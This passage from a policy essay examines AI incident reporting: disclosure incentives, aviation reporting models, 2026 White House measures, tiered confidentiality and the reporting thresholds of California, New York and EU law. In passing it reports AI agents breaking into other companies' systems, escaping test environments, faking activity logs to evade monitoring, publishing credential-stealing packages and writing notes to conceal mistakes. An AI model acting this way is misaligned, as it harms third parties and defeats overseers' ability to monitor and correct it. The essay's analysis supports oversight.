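Polinsky and Shavell also found that the conflict disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it has been. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to pay less for a risky product, so the company gains nothing by hiding the risk. But this works only if victims receive full compensation. That is doubtful for a catastrophe, which could kill the victims and bankrupt the developer.

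### What outsiders can infer from silence

Keeping a bad result secret is less useful if everyone infers from the silence that the result was bad. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers how this inference can force companies to disclose results even when no law requires it, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose customers know that five developers ran the same safety test and that the scores were 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, but not who got which. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume that each developer scored the average, 70. The developers with 90 and 80 therefore publish. The average of the remaining three is 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The average of the last two is 55, so the developer with 60 publishes, and customers can work out that the remaining developer scored lowest.

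Customers can infer a bad result from a developer's silence only if they know the developer ran the test, and in AI they often don't. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a dangerous model, and a representative half of the 100 run a test. Forty get a good result and publish it, while ten get a bad result and keep quiet. The other 50 have nothing to publish, and ten of them have dangerous models without knowing it. Of the 60 silent developers, 20 have dangerous models, or one in three. Customers therefore have some reason to be suspicious of silent developers, but they can't tell which ten are hiding a bad result. If all 100 had run the test, only the 20 with dangerous models would be silent.

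Unravelling can also discourage testing. If customers know that a developer ran a test and treat silence as bad news, a developer with a bad result loses *L* whether or not it publishes. In the model above, it would then prefer not to run the test, unless customers were just as suspicious of developers that never test.

Legislators can avoid this problem by making the test compulsory, but a developer can still choose how thorough it is. Suppose a thorough test costs 1 and always finds the danger, while a superficial one costs 0.5 and misses it half the time. With *L* at 2, the thorough test leaves the developer 0.2 ahead on average. The superficial test finds a danger 10% of the time and produces a reassuring result the other 90%, which leaves the developer 1.1 ahead on average (1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5).

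A safe harbour alone would therefore not lead to good tests. With these numbers, the developer does better with the thorough test only if it expects to lose more than 9 whenever it misses a danger. This suggests that penalties should be light when a developer finds and reports a danger, and much heavier when it conceals one or fails to find one that a competent test would have revealed.

### Non-punitive reporting in aviation

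The best-known attempt to remove the fear of blame is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can use it to report mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, chose NASA to run the system, and NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way.

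By 2023 the system had received more than 2 million reports. Wei and Heim regard it as the gold standard for voluntary reporting and note that it has revealed safety information that no other source had. They attribute its success partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the reports come from individuals, who may worry most about losing a licence. An AI developer worries more about lawsuits, lost customers and helping its competitors, and a regulator's promise not to punish it would address none of these. The closest equivalent in AI would be an engineer who wants to report her own team's mistake and needs protection from both her employer and the government.

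In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential incident reporting for air traffic controllers. Controllers could be fined for failing to report an incident, but those who reported promptly were safe from punishment unless the case involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. The figures usually quoted are about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after.

These figures count reports, so they do not show that flying became safer. They also do not show how much of the increase came from the promised protection, rather than from the duty to report or the publicity around the new system. Still, a sixtyfold increase is hard to explain unless controllers had previously left many incidents unreported. The habit of reporting may also matter. Kolt and colleagues quote an earlier argument that reporting "builds a norm of admitting mistakes".

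Protection does not always persuade companies to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would also be hard to persuade, since they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Those programmes also depend on close cooperation between the regulator and the industry, which in AI could make the regulator too sympathetic to the companies it oversees.

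There is also evidence that accountability makes companies more careful. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that American states' rules requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The rules possibly did this by deterring unsafe practices. These complaints come from consumers rather than the companies, so they are a better measure of harm than the counts of Danish reports.

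Possible penalties do not necessarily stop companies from reporting. By one estimate, medical device manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. A legal duty can therefore produce many reports, although the estimate does not measure how many incidents the manufacturers leave out.

### The White House's demand and its later offer

By autumn 2026, frontier AI developers had good reason to fear blame, since officials in California and the EU were already scrutinising OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic still publicly disclosed incidents of their own.

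Fear may still have delayed some disclosures. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that companies often disclosed such episodes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. But delay is weak evidence of fear, because a company may not have noticed the episode, as with the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment at OpenAI.

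Existing legal duties did little to bring recent incidents to light. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the public heard about the incidents from independent researchers, government testers, developers and the companies that AI agents had broken into.

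The White House at first responded with a threat. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications during testing, the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose such incidents and remedy them. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force described disclosure as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The task force's statement did not specify any penalties or means of enforcement.

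A vague threat is a poor way to encourage candour, because a developer that reports cannot tell what consequences it will face, while one that keeps quiet is in trouble only if somebody finds out. In the model, the threat raises *L* by an unknown amount without requiring anyone to run a test. Other developers will also have noticed that the threat came straight after a company had reported itself.

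The task force soon put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

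Reuters reported that task force members also met on 12 November to discuss how providers of critical infrastructure, which includes banking and energy, could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, gives a broader account, in which officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents, because current enforcement standards might discourage sharing. Reuters's account is more reliable, and it mentioned no 12-month period and described protection for infrastructure providers.

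A White House memo dated 7 December confirmed that agencies have 12 months but did not settle the question of AI developers. Stan (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* that agencies are to spend that time encouraging companies to share information voluntarily, including about incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies are also to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, although companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. Geller (2026) reports in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that the White House told agencies to "immediately review" their existing policies.

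The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, called the memo a message to owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", as The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) reports. These could include AI developers, but the memo is about cybersecurity, which covers only part of what developers might report. An agent breaking into another company's servers is clearly a cybersecurity incident, but a model writing notes that tell itself to conceal mistakes probably is not.

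The 12 months also appear to be time for agencies to do this work, not a year of immunity for companies. A developer that reports an incident now cannot know what protection it will receive. The White House can direct federal agencies, but a memo cannot stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

Suppose that in the model, a developer's loss *L* of 10 consists of 2 in federal penalties, 5 in lawsuits and 3 in lost customers, and that the developer prefers to test only when *L* is below 3. If federal agencies waive their penalties entirely, *L* falls only to 8. Even a complete shield from penalties and lawsuits would only lower *L* to 3, since no government can force customers to stay, and at 3 the developer has no preference either way.

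The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. A temporary extension keeps these protections in place until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The News International describes a White House memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the law. However, an AI developer may have to report what its own agent did to somebody else, which is harder than sharing details of an attack by outsiders.

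Some groups oppose any further protection. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, criticises a Senate proposal to limit both the liability of large technology companies and states' power to take action against them. EPIC considers this the wrong time, given threats to data security and the rapid spread of AI.

### What each kind of protection costs victims

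Suppose the shop whose AI agent erased its customer records lost $400,000, and the developer admits in its incident report that staff had seen the same behaviour in testing. If the shop can use the report in court, it has a 60% chance of recovering its full loss, for an expected recovery of $240,000. Without the report, its chance is 30% and the expected recovery is $120,000.

| Protection | What the developer gains | Average recovery for the shop |
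|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nobody can sue or penalise it over an incident it reports | $0 |
| Limited use as evidence | The shop cannot use the report in court | $120,000 |
| Reduced penalties | The regulator charges a smaller fine | $240,000 |
| Separate channels | Its candid analysis goes to a body that cannot punish it, while the regulator and the shop receive the basic facts | $120,000 to $240,000, depending on what those facts reveal |

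Immunity encourages reporting most strongly, but it makes the shop pay for the developer's mistake. It also weakens the developer's reason to prevent the mistake, since reporting it would excuse it. A government could compensate victims from a fund instead, as the United States does for people injured by certain vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A levy on frontier developers could pay for a similar fund, although the rate would be hard to set when nobody knows how much harm to expect.

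An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield developers from liability for the most serious harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A court can easily check whether a developer published a report, but publication is poor evidence that the developer was careful. Victims of a negligent developer would lose their claims in exchange for safety reports, which large developers will have to publish anyway under the law Illinois enacted in 2026.

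**Limiting the use of reports as evidence** leaves the shop free to sue, but the shop has to prove its case with other evidence. Under American law, people suing over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, but they can use factual material that its investigators collected. The same distinction would suit AI. A developer's explanation of what went wrong could be inadmissible, while its logs and test results could still be used. If the rule covered those records too, a developer could keep damaging ones out of court by attaching them to a report.

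**Reduced penalties** cost the shop nothing directly, although a smaller fine may do less to deter the next mistake. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that discover violations through their own audits, report them promptly and correct them. It can still recover whatever a company saved by breaking the rules, so that companies do not profit from breaking them and then confessing. However, reduced penalties do not lessen the threat of lawsuits, which may be the developer's main worry.

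With separate channels, the shop at least learns what happened, but it is hard to decide what the confidential body may pass on. If the body knows that an agent is still erasing customers' records but its promise of confidentiality to the developer prevents it from warning other shops, those shops remain at risk. The body would therefore need a narrow power to warn of continuing dangers, ideally without naming the developer. Developers would also need to trust that courts and regulators could not obtain their reports later.

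These protections can be combined in ways that take very little from victims. An engineer could report a mistake without risking her job or a personal penalty, while her employer remained liable to the shop. The employer could receive a smaller fine for reporting promptly, on condition that it told the shop, kept the logs and fixed the fault. A developer that concealed the incident would lose the discount and pay a higher penalty, so it would have more to fear from hiding the incident than from reporting it.

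## What to publish and what to keep confidential

Even a developer with no fear of blame should keep some information confidential. If its model can explain how to make a nerve agent, its system card should not include the explanation. Developers and governments have several reasons for secrecy, and they often apply more than one to the same document. Each reason justifies withholding information from different people and for a different length of time.

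### Four reasons for secrecy

An information hazard is true information that would help someone cause harm if it spread. This is a reason to withhold it from anyone who doesn't need it to prevent the harm, including most officials and most of the developer's own staff. How long it should stay secret depends on what defences are available. A software flaw is much less dangerous once people have installed the fix, but instructions for making a virus more contagious could stay dangerous for decades.

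A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it. A developer can reasonably withhold it from the public, since competitors would see it too, but not from a regulator that can keep it confidential. The secret loses its value once competitors work out the same method, which in AI may take only months.

The public benefit of publishing information sometimes outweighs the commercial value of keeping it confidential. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) applies this test to facts a developer knows before it starts training a model. For example, publishing the date when training is expected to end would help competitors time their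 own releases, but would also give schools, universities and job centres time to prepare.

National security can justify withholding information from foreign governments and from anyone without a security clearance, but not from cleared officials. This secrecy needs a review date, because officials rarely get into trouble for leaving a document classified.

Embarrassment justifies at most a short delay to check the facts, but people seldom admit to it and give one of the other three reasons instead. Belfield notes that companies often call their training data commercially sensitive, while critics allege that openness would reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. The same dataset could be commercially sensitive and also contain such evidence.

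Governments can also use secrecy to hide mistakes. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report on national security grounds, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment but described maintenance failures that would have helped the widows' case. An appeals court later accepted that details of the bomber itself might have been sensitive at the time, so it is still hard to prove why the Air Force withheld the report.

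It would help to require anyone who withholds safety information to state who could use it to do harm, or which competitor would gain from it, and what event would end the secrecy. A developer that only wanted to avoid embarrassment would find this hard to do.

### Who receives what

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different levels of detail about the same matter. Computer security specialists already do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that runs from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. Kolt and colleagues propose tiers for frontier AI based on the type of information:

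| Category | What it includes | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, including methods, data and computing power; current and expected uses | Governments |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; incidents and near misses; dangerous capabilities | Governments, other developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Alignment methods, safeguards and monitoring; security standards, staff screening and internal reviews | Governments, other developers and independent experts |

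Governments would receive all three categories, but not every agency would see everything. A developer might tell only some agencies about a capability that could help an attacker. Kolt and colleagues also say that the officials who receive reports need to be able to keep the information secure, understand it and act on it impartially.

The table reserves the first category for governments to protect trade secrets. But Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that alignment methods, which make a model behave as intended, fit two categories. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots less likely to give dangerous advice and far more useful. Competitors would receive such a method if it were reported as a safeguard, in the third category, but not if it were reported as a capability, in the first.

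The detailed examples contain similar overlaps. A list of known flaws in the software a developer uses would go only to governments, but the results of the developer's vulnerability scans, which could reveal the same flaws, would also go to competitors and experts. Evaluations of a model's skills in biological science would go only to governments, while evaluations of its ability to help with dangerous biology would go to all three audiences, even though one test might measure both.

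A better approach is to ask what each recipient would do with the information. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) takes this approach to cyberattack reports, arguing that governments should first work out which decisions a report is meant to inform, since those decisions determine what it has to contain.

Suppose a new training method stops an AI agent from hiding its mistakes and also helps it complete 10% more tasks. A competitor whose agents hide their mistakes needs the method. Government testers need evidence that it works, and customers need to know which products use it. The developer could publish the evidence at once but wait six months to share the method with competitors, which would still give the developer a head start. If hidden mistakes were putting lives at risk, six months would be too long, and a regulator might have to make the developer license the method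 for a fee.

### One discovery, four reports

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to examine 200 widely used programs, at $80 per program. The model finds 12 serious flaws that nobody knew about, or one per $1,333 spent. The worst is in a free program that opens compressed files. Three volunteers maintain it, and 100,000 servers in hospitals and businesses rely on it. An attacker could take over any of these servers by sending it a specially made file.

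| Audience | What the developer sends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the affected software | The exact location of their own flaw, a file that triggers it and a suggested repair | The other flaws; the model's test results |
| The government's cyber agency | All 12 programs and the severity of each flaw; which owners have replied; the model's success rate and cost; whether it can turn a flaw into a working attack; the planned release date | The files that trigger the flaws, unless the agency needs them to check the findings; the training method |
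| Other developers | How the test worked, which tools the model had, its success rate and cost, and which safeguards stopped it | The names of the programs and all details of the flaws; the training method |
| The public, at first | That the model can find serious flaws, that the owners are working on repairs, and who will have access to the model | The names of the programs and all details of the flaws |
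| The public, after each repair | The program's name and the version to install, followed later by a full technical account | The training method |

The volunteers need the exact details to repair their program, but they have no use for the details of the other 11 flaws. Every extra copy of those details could also leak.

The agency needs the whole list to see, for instance, that five of the 12 programs run in hospitals, so that it can warn hospitals to prepare for urgent updates. It can also find help for three volunteers who may be struggling and ask the developer to postpone the model's release until the repairs are ready.

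Other developers need to know whether their own models can do the same thing. They can find out by running the test on old versions of programs whose flaws are already public, so they don't need to know about the new flaws.

Naming a program before its repair is ready would tell attackers where to look, and the public would have nothing to install. But even without the names, the first announcement lets businesses plan for more frequent updates and legislators ask who will get access to the model. It could be as short as this: "Our unreleased model found 12 serious flaws in 200 widely used programs. We have told the people who maintain them. We will name each program when a repair is ready and publish a full account by 1 September."

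The proposal by Kolt and colleagues does not fit newly discovered software flaws well. Descriptions of the flaws would go to governments, competitors and experts, but not to the software's owners, who are the only people able to repair it.

### What the rules keep confidential

California's SB 53 lets a developer remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but they would struggle to challenge a vague explanation without seeing the full text.

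Incident reports get more protection. The public cannot use California's public records law to obtain them or the summaries of developers' risk assessments for internal use of their models. Instead, starting in January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of incidents that combines the details and omits developers' names.

New York similarly exempts incident reports from its Freedom of Information Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Starting in 2028, the state must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, combined information. A member of the public who reports an incident to the state may not be able to get the developer's report on the same event.

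These exemptions limit what people can demand from the state, but a developer can still publish its own report. The public therefore depends on the developer's goodwill for any detailed account. If the developer publishes nothing, people in New York may wait a year or more for a summary that does not name the company.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can require developers to hand over information that includes trade secrets, and the officials who receive it must keep it confidential. Under the Code of Practice, developers also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. This gives regulators more information than the public, but the condition "where necessary" leaves developers plenty of room to publish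 little.

American federal agencies treat the public as a separate audience. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, lists ten voluntary practices. The last three concern reporting:

- coordinate with affected parties
- notify the government
- share information publicly

The guidance also advises developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. If OpenAI had operated an effective channel like this in July 2026, a company that suspected OpenAI's agents of breaking into its systems could have asked OpenAI directly.

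Including affected parties improves on the state laws, which direct incident reports to officials rather than victims. If an agent enters a company's servers, the company needs to know, before any yearly summary comes out, which accounts and files the agent reached. But the guidance is voluntary, so a developer can follow the first two reporting practices and ignore the third.

### Two channels for cyber incidents

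The United States already has a system for reporting cyberattacks that is meant to combine publicity with confidentiality. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, requires public companies to tell investors about serious incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, companies must disclose an incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company.

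The second channel is confidential. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to collect reports from companies that run critical infrastructure. These reports are exempt from public records requests, so they can include the technical details that other companies need to defend themselves. CISA can pass those details on without naming the victim. For example, if an attack disrupts a bank's payments, the bank tells its investors about the disruption and tells CISA which software the attackers exploited.

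Only the public channel is fully working. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported in July that CISA had missed its legal deadline for the rule that would make the confidential reports compulsory. CISA has since sent the final version to the White House budget office, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. It was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' methods.

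The SEC adopted its rule in July 2023 over the objections of two Republican commissioners, according to LexBlog, and Republicans now hold the majority. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal the rule or narrow it significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). Companies were still filing reports under it that summer. The groups opposing the public rule also want Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing (Pape, 2026, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*). If the SEC repeals its rule before CISA's takes effect, companies will no longer have to report to investors, and officials will still be relying largely on voluntary reports.

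The banks' argument has some merit. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* summarises a 2025 petition arguing that companies might have to disclose attacks still in progress and reveal information that ransomware groups could exploit. In November 2023, the ransomware group AlphV reported its own victim to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the disclosure rule was not yet in force.

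The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule lets the US Attorney General delay a disclosure that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, as *sec cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* explains. Companies can also correct an early report. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the SEC's form, describes how River Financial Corp filed a report on 25 June 2026 and then amended it three times.

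A similar pair of channels, a short public notice and a detailed confidential report, would suit AI incidents. But the cyber rules would not be enough, because they require the victim to report an attack. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the agent's developer often has the best evidence, even though the developer's own systems may be unharmed. The federal guidance reflects this difference by defining an AI system as the source of a control incident and a computer system as the target of a cybersecurity incident.

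### Complacent agencies and irreversible leaks

The strongest argument for openness is that it lets outsiders object when officials ignore a serious warning. If the report is secret, outsiders don't know the warning exists. Officials may also lack the knowledge to recognise a serious warning. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up.

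A confidential report is of little use if the agency receiving it has too few people to read it, and CISA has had trouble with staffing too. In September, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported on the agency's efforts to recruit. A month later, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign of CISA in the government's newest AI security project, although CISA did help write the October guidance.

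Outside experts also find errors that officials miss. The claim that restaurant grades had prevented illness in Los Angeles influenced policy for years, until independent researchers re-examined the data. Far fewer people could catch such a mistake in a secret safety assessment.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that an agency can release a confidential report later but can't take back a published one. If ten million people can read instructions for making a weapon, it takes only one of them to cause harm. Outside review could improve the instructions as well as the defences, and an attacker can copy a method much faster than a government can stockpile a vaccine.

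Confidential channels can leak as well. In January 2024, an intruder got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken the data, but the breach shows the danger of collecting many companies' weaknesses in one place. Healey cites a government count that found 22 federal agencies have their own requirements for reporting cyber incidents, and only three of those agencies accept another agency's form. Sending the same sensitive details to several agencies takes more work and gives thieves more places to steal them from.

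The argument for secrecy is strongest for methods, such as the steps in an attack or the design of a weapon. It is much weaker for the facts the public needs to judge an agency, including when a warning arrived, how serious it was and what officials did about it. An agency could publish a log of these facts without revealing any methods. In the software example, an entry might read: "3 March: serious flaws in widely used software; owners informed; developer has postponed release." If the entry hadn't changed by September, journalists could ask the agency why.

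A log would not let outsiders check whether the developer's technical claims were correct. For that, somebody independent has to see the details.

### Delays, summaries and cleared experts

Delayed publication works well when a flaw can be fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. The deadline prevents the maker from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely.

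In the earlier example, immediate publication would expose all 100,000 servers. If the developer instead waits 60 days and 70% of the servers have the repair by then, publication would expose only 30,000. However, there is a 20% chance that attackers discover the flaw before the repair is ready, which would expose all the servers. On average, waiting exposes 44,000 servers (20% of 100,000 plus 80% of 30,000), less than half as many as immediate publication.

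Suppose that competing models can find the same flaw, which raises the chance of early discovery to 80%. The average rises to 86,000, and waiting achieves little. A delay that made sense when only one developer had the capability may no longer do so, so the developer and the agency should shorten it as other models gain the capability.

Some dangers cannot be fixed, so publishing a method for making a biological weapon after 90 days would be as reckless as publishing it immediately. But a developer can usually say when its staff noticed a problem and what they did about it without helping an attacker, so safety is seldom a reason to delay publishing this information.

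Anonymising summaries protects developers' identities less well because there are so few of them at the frontier. If a state reports that two developers had five incidents between them last year, a developer that had two can work out that the other had three. Outsiders can often guess who was involved too. For example, they would connect OpenAI with a summary of a break-in by hundreds of agents at an AI company in July 2026, even if the summary didn't mention OpenAI.

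Statistical agencies often protect people's privacy by withholding any number based on only a few cases. Applying this rule to AI incidents could leave a yearly summary almost empty. A state could combine several years or several types of incident, but the summary would be too late or too vague to help anyone make a decision.

Another problem with removing names is that it spares developers embarrassment without making a dangerous method any safer to publish. Anonymity makes more sense when competitors warn each other, though Kolt and colleagues would still let suitable government bodies see who sent the warnings. It works poorly for informing the public, who need to know which company's products to avoid.

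Cleared outside experts can read what the public cannot, but how much they can help depends on what they may examine. In 1993 the US government invited five outside cryptographers to review Skipjack, a secret encryption method for a chip that would let officials decode private calls. They found no significant weakness, and the method held up reasonably well after the government published it in 1998. But their findings covered only the encryption method. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, discovered that users could get around a different part of the system, the one that gave officials access.

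The outside review of the Hugging Face breach had a similar limitation, since it left out OpenAI's safeguards and response. An agency could appoint outside reviewers itself, let them follow the evidence beyond their original questions, and allow the developer to remove dangerous details but not criticism. The reviewers should also publish a list of what they were not allowed to examine, so that other researchers know where to look.

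## Which events to report and how soon

A reporting rule needs a trigger, meaning the kind of event a developer must report, and a deadline. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment on a Monday and spends two days on the open internet without doing damage. On Wednesday it enters a hospital's appointment system and deletes 300 bookings.

Engineers at other developers could learn most of what they need from Monday's escape, so a rule meant to help them learn should cover near misses. The hospital needs a phone call on Wednesday, before anyone knows how the agent got out. A court deciding whether the developer owes compensation needs proof of which patients missed treatment and why, which could take a year to establish. A statistician needs every developer to count the same kinds of event in the same way each year. If a law widened its definition of a reportable event in June and reports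 rose from 40 to 90, nobody could tell from the increase whether agents had become more dangerous.

A rule that waits for proven harm would reach the hospital too late and tell the engineers nothing about escapes that ended well. A rule that covers every escape would help the engineers, but most of the events it sent to a prosecutor would have no victims. The main rules for frontier models draw the line in very different places:

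| Rule | Events to report | Deadline for the first report | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Probably below the threshold |
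| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Serious incidents" | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | OpenAI reported it, but the legal duty is uncertain |
| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | No legal deadline, because the guidance is voluntary | A control incident |

### Why California did not require a report

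AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
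- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

The Hugging Face breach seems to have been a loss of control, but SB 53 covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. The damage was also far too small to count as a catastrophe. A data theft could count, because the law includes intangible property, but only if the loss exceeded $1 billion.

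The rule on deception comes closest to requiring a report. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, not whether they would deceive the company. OpenAI would then have to report the deception only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer has to make that judgment about its own model, and it has good reason to answer no.

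A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law does not aim to capture every cybersecurity problem at an AI developer. This explanation describes the law fairly but does not address the faked logs.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. The law requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of an incident.

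Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Accountability therefore did not depend on an incident report. But officials can only send a subpoena once they know there is something to investigate, and here they learned it from public announcements.

The result would probably be the same in New York, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories. Its deadline is shorter, and it starts once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

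### Why the EU duty is uncertain

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, disputes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the European rules are much better than California's, even though OpenAI's report to the EU makes them look that way. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose. They did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

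Under that definition, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the EU's sense. Property is the only plausible category, and in this part of the Act it seems to mean physical objects. The agents damaged none, so a literal reading would require no report. California's law counts intangible property but sets a billion-dollar minimum, which the EU does not.

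Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that the self-copying example shows a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording and also lists cyberattacks by a model among the risks that developers must manage. Neither document binds companies or courts, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

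The Act may also not cover the model that did most of the damage, because the Act applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release that one. LawAI responds that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. A report about Sol's role would make little sense without describing the other model. But if a future breach involved only unreleased models, a developer could argue that it had no duty to report.

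OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests that this uncertainty matters. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The report on Hugging Face is therefore weak evidence that the European reporting duty works, because the victim had already made the attack public.

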